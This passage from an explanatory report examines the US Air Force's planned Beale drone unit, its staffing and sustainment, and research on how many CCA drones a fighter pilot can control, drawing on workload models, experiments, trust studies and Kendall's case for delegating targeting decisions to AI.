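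"Preferred" means the Air Force has chosen the site it wants but has not made a final decision. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the effects of a major project before committing to it. For a new flying unit, those effects could include noise, air pollution and damage to wetlands. The agency can go ahead if an initial assessment finds no significant harm; otherwise, it must write a longer environmental impact statement. It must also consider the effects of doing nothing. The Air Force must complete this work before it can confirm the base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots*, so Beale could still lose the unit.

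### Few flights and few people

Since CCAs don't need to fly for practice, as pilots do, the Air Force plans to keep the ARU's aircraft in a "fly-ready status" and fly them as little as possible. Flying less reduces wear and repairs, so the unit needs fewer maintainers.

A spokesperson said that the number of people needed would be "an order of magnitude lower than traditional fighter or RPA units" (RPA means remotely piloted aircraft, such as the Reaper). A unit that would normally need 300 people might therefore need about 30, though the Air Force has not published an actual figure. Part of the reduction compared with a Reaper squadron would come from not needing someone at a ground station to steer each CCA. But a tenfold cut would also require far fewer maintainers, which depends on the aircraft staying in working order while parked.

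Aircraft in storage still need inspections, and maintainers who seldom launch one may be slow when a war starts. The ARU would then have to go quickly from almost no flying to heavy flying, with enough spare parts already in stock. In October 2026, well over a year after the staffing claim, Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads Air Force Materiel Command, said that "we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework for the CCAs". Harper (2026), in *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*, also reported her saying that the centre that carries out major repairs had about 2,600 unfilled posts and that the service was $14 billion short of what it needed for spare parts. Hurry said that planning was starting early enough to have suppliers ready. Even so, the tenfold saving looks more like a design goal than the result of a finished maintenance plan.

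The Air Force would not say whether the ARU's aircraft would fly to a war or be shipped in crates. Emerald Flag showed that they can fly across the United States. Hawaii is about 2,400 miles from California, much farther than that flight, so they may have to cross the Pacific by ship or cargo aircraft unless they can fly much farther than they have shown publicly.

### Where fighter pilots will train

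Fighter pilots will not go to Beale to learn how to direct CCAs. The spokesperson said that the ARU "is not a schoolhouse" and would only provide aircraft for operations. The Air Force has not announced where that training will take place.

*F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the F-22 will be the first fighter to direct CCAs, so its pilots will need this training first. They could probably learn most of the procedures in simulators at their own bases and then practise with real drones at large exercises. This would fit the plan to fly CCAs rarely, but it conflicts with Bartlett's point about trust. If the drones stay on the ground to save money, many pilots may have flown with one only a few times before they have to rely on it in combat.

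At his confirmation hearing in October 2025, Wilsbach told senators that CCAs would probably have "their own squadrons" rather than join existing fighter squadrons, according to Defense Daily's *USAF CCAs May Have Their Own Squadrons*. Losey (2025) reported in *US Air Force drone wingmen to get own squadrons, chief nominee says* that the drones would disperse to fly with crewed jets when needed, and that the Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve might have CCA squadrons as well.

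Separate squadrons let specialists look after all the drones together, and the Air Force can send the drones wherever they are most useful. But fighter pilots would not share a base with the people who prepare their drones, so they would have fewer chances to plan flights together and discuss mistakes afterwards. The Air Force has not said whether the ARU would be one of these squadrons or would supply aircraft to them.

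### What the Air Force has settled since May 2025

There is no public record that the Air Force has confirmed Beale as the ARU's home, completed an environmental review for the unit, decided its staffing or set an arrival date for its first aircraft. It withheld the timetable in May 2025, citing operational security, so it may have made some of these decisions without announcing them.

In November 2025 Congressman Doug LaMalfa still called Beale the "preferred location" when he announced $22 million for a new operations building there. His press release, published in the Gridley Herald as *LaMalfa, Schiff Deliver $22 Million for Beale Air Force Base Modernization Project* (2025), linked the building to CCAs, but the building's main purpose is to support the high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft already at Beale. Congressman Mike Thompson later requested $182.3 million for the same complex.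 His request, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Community Project Funding Requests* (2026), cites the needs of the reconnaissance mission and does not mention CCAs, so the building is weak evidence that the drones are coming.

The Air Force published a draft environmental review for Beale in December 2025, but it does not appear to be the one the ARU needs. The *Draft Environmental Assessment for Flightline Installation Development at Beale Air Force Base* (Department of the Air Force, 2025) covers 15 projects, including a fitness centre and a shed for firefighting vehicles. The projects come from base plans dated 2015 and 2018, long before the Air Force chose Beale for CCAs. The drones do not appear in the table of contents or the list of abbreviations.

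General Atomics delivered a new FQ-42 to Creech on 18 September 2026, and Anduril had not yet named a base for the Fury (Stassis 2026, *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*). The FQ-42 went to Creech for testing, so the delivery does not rule out Beale as the home of the ARU.

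## How many uncrewed aircraft a pilot can manage

Officials and companies have suggested that one fighter pilot could direct two to eight CCAs. In mid-2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory announced a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in which the crews of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in flight. In October 2026 a fighter pilot directed an actual CCA in flight for the first time, and that flight involved only one drone. At I/ITSEC, a training and simulation conference, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned on 1 December 2026 of "drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

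### Too much data and too many decisions

Cropsey described two problems that need different solutions. The first is the amount of information. The Air Force wants data from as many sensors as possible, and each CCA will add its own position, fuel state, weapons and radar contacts to what the pilot already has to read. The second is deciding where the drones should go and what they should attack, which Cropsey said would have to be "a relatively simple set of decisions" in a large, fast fight.

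Software could merge the radar contacts from four drones into one picture, which would give the pilot less to read but just as many decisions to make. Giving all four drones a single order would reduce the decisions, but the pilot might still need to read four sets of reports first.

Cropsey wants the controls to resemble a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. He said that cognitive load (the demand that tasks place on attention, memory and judgement) was "literally overwhelming" operators, but he was speaking about operators in general and cited no CCA test. His warning therefore doesn't show that pilots have failed with any particular number of drones. It still deserves attention, because his office buys the aircraft and has little reason to exaggerate their problems.

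### Where the ratios come from

A control ratio of 3:1 means one crewed fighter directs three CCAs. Trevithick found past figures ranging from 3:1 to 8:1 and could not determine which one the Air Force now uses. The published figures come from different kinds of sources, and none is accompanied by public data on pilot workload.

The oldest official figure, two CCAs per fighter, is lower still. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall used it in 2023 to reach a total of 1,000 CCAs. According to Janes, he described the total as "somewhat arbitrary" and said he did not know what the final ratio would be. *ACC Boss* (Tirpak 2023) reported that General Mark Kelly, who then led Air Combat Command, wanted pilots to learn to operate one CCA before the Air Force asked them to control two or more.

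The 3:1 ratio is the low end of another of Kendall's planning ranges. According to Rosenberg, Kendall said in September 2024 that he had started with three to five CCAs per fighter and that the Air Force was then discussing "bigger numbers than that". Defense Daily's *USAF Examining ‘Trade Space’ for Number of CCAs* also describes five as a planning number and reports that programme officials were looking at a range of options.

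The 8:1 ratio is a manufacturer's claim. Jim Taiclet, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, told investors in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control "up to eight autonomous drones", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Lockheed makes the F-35 and benefits if customers think it controls drones well. Sending orders to eight drones through an interface is also much easier than managing them in a fight. A 2022 paper by the Mitchell Institute, an air-power research organisation, suggests six or seven per fighter.

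Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, came closest to offering evidence. On the same day as Taiclet's call, he said that tests and simulations had supported larger ratios than the service expected. But the number is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether "larger" means four or eight. They also cannot tell how hard the simulated enemy fought.

Some of these figures may also measure different things. The number of drones bought per fighter can differ from the number each pilot directs. If the Air Force buys two drones for every fighter, for example, four fighters could share eight drones, with one pilot directing most of them while the others concentrate on flying and shooting.

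### A formula for the upper limit

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from the share of a person's time that each robot takes. If each takes a fifth, the person can operate five. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, expressed the same relationship in terms of two periods of time:

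number of drones = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. The person can attend to other drones while the first works unattended, so the total number they can manage is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the first drone.

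In an invented example, a drone can work unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The formula gives 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five drones, for someone at a desk with nothing else to do. If flying the fighter takes half the pilot's attention, each interaction might take 60 seconds, and the number falls to three.

The estimate of three drones may be too high, because it assumes that the pilot can handle a drone and fly the fighter at the same time for a full minute. If the pilot instead alternated between them, spending 30 seconds on a drone, 30 on the fighter, 30 on the next drone and so on, each of the three drones would wait 150 seconds between turns, longer than the 120 seconds it can go without attention. The pilot could then manage only two drones.

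Combat would also change the formula's inputs, so a single control ratio cannot describe the whole mission. Crandall and colleagues pointed out that robots can be left unattended for less time in more complicated surroundings. A drone that can patrol unattended for 120 seconds might need new orders every 30 seconds once an enemy fighter turns towards it. With a 60-second interaction time, the formula then gives 1.5 drones, or one in practice. A pilot might therefore lead several drones comfortably to a patrol area but be able to direct only one of them closely in combat.

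### What the formula leaves out

Crandall and colleagues offered the formula as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. CCAs in the same fight would depend on each other, because moving one can leave a gap that another has to fill. The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time, but if two need it at once, one must wait. A pilot who returns to a drone also needs a moment to work out what it has been doing, and its situation may get worse in the meantime.

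Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to the model. The time a drone waits in a queue, or because the operator has not noticed its problem, is added to interaction time in the denominator. In the invented example, an average wait of 60 seconds would reduce the number of drones the operator can manage from three to two.

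The researchers measured the delays in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack enemy air defences. The drones followed a plan, which the participants had to change when something unexpected happened. Including the delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could manage by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of computer help the participants had. The same cuts would reduce the five drones in the example to between one and three.

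Most of the delay came from people not noticing problems. These delays averaged about 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. Participants forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it. They were not flying an aircraft themselves, so a fighter pilot would have even less time to look for such mistakes. Only three people used each version of the computer help, so the percentages are rough.

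Cummings and Mitchell also cited earlier research in which performance got much worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula assumes the operator is busy all the time. In the five-drone example, a 70% limit would leave the operator time for only three drones.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, also criticises the older models as too optimistic. It argues that neglect time mixes up what a robot can do with how a person behaves. It also criticises the models for assuming that a person deals with one robot at a time, so they cannot account for an order to a whole group. A pilot who can give such orders could manage more aircraft than those models predict. The formation flights of November 2026 therefore matter for workload, although Stassis described them as a demonstration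 of the drones' tactics, not a test of pilot workload.

### What studies of combat pilots have found

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental demand, time pressure and effort of a task. They may also record eye movements or brain activity. Published work on combat drones has only partly established how many aircraft a pilot can manage, and its clearest number comes from a computer model of a pilot.

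In *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Andrews (2020) modelled a pilot in an air battle against four enemy targets. The model indicated that the pilot could fly a fighter and command up to three drones with an acceptable workload, provided the drones could handle much of their own steering and fighting. Models like this are useful for comparing designs, but they cannot reveal a mistake that the modeller did not think of.

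In experiments with people, researchers have often studied attention or trust and fixed the number of drones in advance. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* (2025) measured pilots' awareness only by whether they knew where their several drones were, and it documented specific ways in which that awareness broke down. A pilot also needs to know what each drone is about to do. In another simulation, fighter pilots monitored four CCAs for errors and chose one to strike a ground target, according to PsyPost. That study's main result concerned trust, so it does not establish that four is a safe number in combat.

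The Air Force's own simulations, in which people sat in cockpits and fought a battle together, are more encouraging. Kendall said in July 2026 that crews with CCAs were heavily defeating crews without them and "not losing any manned fighters", as Defense News (2026) reported. If the account is accurate, pilots can benefit from the drones despite the extra work. But Kendall started the CCA programme, and he did not say how many drones each pilot managed or give any measure of workload. A side with more aircraft and missiles could win even if its pilots used their drones badly.

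Olsen and Goodrich described a test that would help show how many drones a pilot can manage. The researcher gives someone more robots than they can use and counts, at intervals, how many are still doing useful work. The Experimental Operations Unit could run this test in its simulators at Nellis, adding CCAs until the extra ones sat idle or pilots began to fly their own aircraft worse.

Cropsey and Kendall both favour simulation, but it cannot reproduce everything that makes a real fight tiring. Pilots in a fixed simulator do not feel the forces of a hard turn and know that nobody will die. The simulated drone also behaves as its programmers expect, with faults and jamming that someone chose in advance. Exercises such as Emerald Flag can expose some of the problems that simulators miss, but they cannot reproduce the fear of being shot down.

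### Remedies and what they cost

A better display addresses Cropsey's worry about data most directly. The British company BAE Systems has unveiled a helmet display intended to let a fighter pilot act as a one-person command centre (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*). It is also considering how to direct CCAs from a large screen planned for the Eurofighter Typhoon (Aviation Week, *BAE Systems Exploring Typhoon And CCA Control Concepts*). A helmet display would let pilots look outside more than a tablet does, but anything it shows covers part of the view. Both ideas are still the manufacturer's proposals.

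Simplifying a display removes information that the pilot may need. If one drone classifies an aircraft as hostile and another does not, a merged picture might show a single symbol with no sign of the conflict. A clearer layout also does not necessarily save time. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, replacing a table of text with a coloured timeline did not significantly shorten the time people took to deal with a drone.

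Adding advice from the computer did shorten it. The computer highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. But participants unexpectedly became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and on the harder mission their drones spent longer in queues than those of participants with the plain timeline. A fighter display that constantly suggests better plans could distract a pilot in the same way.

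Voice commands would leave the pilot's hands and eyes free, but in battle the pilot would have to speak them while also listening to the radio. Andrews found that workload peaked during periods of heavy communication, so spoken orders could add to the load when it is already highest. A misheard order also takes time to notice and repeat. Voice would probably work best for short commands such as "return", while tapping a map shows a drone exactly where to go more quickly.

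More autonomy lengthens neglect time, and the CCA programme already relies on autonomy. Slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center (AFLCMC) in 2026 describe the drones as "battle managed" in teams rather than flown. Kunkel said the Air Force had reduced pilots' workload with "simple autonomy, simple algorithms", which could make the software cheaper and more reliable.

Increasing neglect time can help less than the formula suggests. With 60-second interactions, doubling neglect time to 240 seconds raises the number of drones a pilot can manage from three to five. But a pilot who has not looked at a drone for four minutes has more to catch up on. If that lengthens each interaction to 90 seconds, the number drops back to three. Olsen and Goodrich also warned that a more capable robot can need more complicated instructions.

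Cummings and Mitchell tested a highly automated system that armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. It had the smallest loss of predicted capacity, but the loss was still 36% because people continued to miss problems. The Air Force could not easily use such a system on a CCA because its rule requires a person to decide on weapon release, and an operator may fail to object without having made a decision.

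Autonomy could also help fly the fighter itself. That would free some of the attention the fighter takes up, which in the example was half of the pilot's total and cut the number of drones from five to three. But the pilot would then have to watch the autopilot. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes an experiment that looked for ways to help pilots divide their attention between checking the autonomy and doing other work.

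Finally, the pilot could share the drones with other crews. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* examines whether to control drones from a fighter or from elsewhere. The back-seat officer in a two-seat F-15 or the crew of a radar aircraft could manage some of them, but the F-22 has no second seat. According to Trevithick, the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another.

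Each handover takes time, and the new controller needs to learn what the drone is doing and what it has permission to do. Kunkel argued that a drone is less likely to lose contact with a person in a nearby aircraft, so moving control further away would give up one of the main reasons for putting it in the cockpit. Sharing control looks most useful before and after the fight, when other crews could handle the routine work of getting drones to and from the area. During the fight, it could add to the pilot's work by requiring coordination with another person as well as with the drones.

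### Trust, over-reliance and "let the AI do it"

All these remedies depend on pilots trusting the drones to the right degree. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, argued in 2022 that teamwork with people would affect a CCA's usefulness more than its weapons or sensors. She wanted operators involved early in development so that they would learn what the drones could do (Losey 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*).

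Distrust directly reduces the number of drones a pilot can manage. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who do not trust a robot step in much sooner. In the invented example, a pilot who checks each drone after 40 seconds, although it could work unattended for 120, can manage only one while also flying the fighter. Better software would not help that pilot until he or she had enough experience with the drones to check them less often.

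Too much trust is harder to spot, because everything seems to go well until a drone makes a mistake. In the simulation PsyPost described, an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust. This may be healthy if they kept relying on the good drones and watched the bad one, but it would be dangerous if they kept relying on the bad one too. The Air Force needs to measure both how much pilots say they trust the aircraft and whether they catch errors.

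Kendall has argued for going further and giving machines some of the decisions. At a Mitchell Institute event in July 2026, he said that when AI becomes better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it", according to Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*. He pointed out that people, unlike software, get tired and frightened. He had also flown in an F-16 under AI control and judged the AI at least as good as the best pilots at the manoeuvres he saw. Giving decisions to machines would do more than any display to address Cropsey's concern about the number of decisions.

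His examples are easier than the decision he wants to hand over. The F-16's software had to manoeuvre the jet without dropping below 10,000 feet, a clear limit it could measure. He also imagined AI choosing perfectly between pop-up targets on a rifle range, where the designers know which targets are hostile. In an air battle, the hard part may be telling whether a distant aircraft is an enemy when sensor readings conflict, and there may be no reliable answer to check the software against until after the shot.

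Kendall's conditions were that the military be confident the AI performs better, that the machine outperform people even at their best, and that operators be thoroughly trained. Kunkel has been less willing to remove the person, saying that fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war". But keeping a pilot in the decision is a weak safeguard if the pilot has several drones to watch and a few seconds to approve what the software recommends.

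Kendall's most practical proposal was to record operators' decisions in simulations and check whether their interventions were necessary. Those records could show how many drones pilots can manage before they stop catching the software's mistakes and start approving whatever it suggests.
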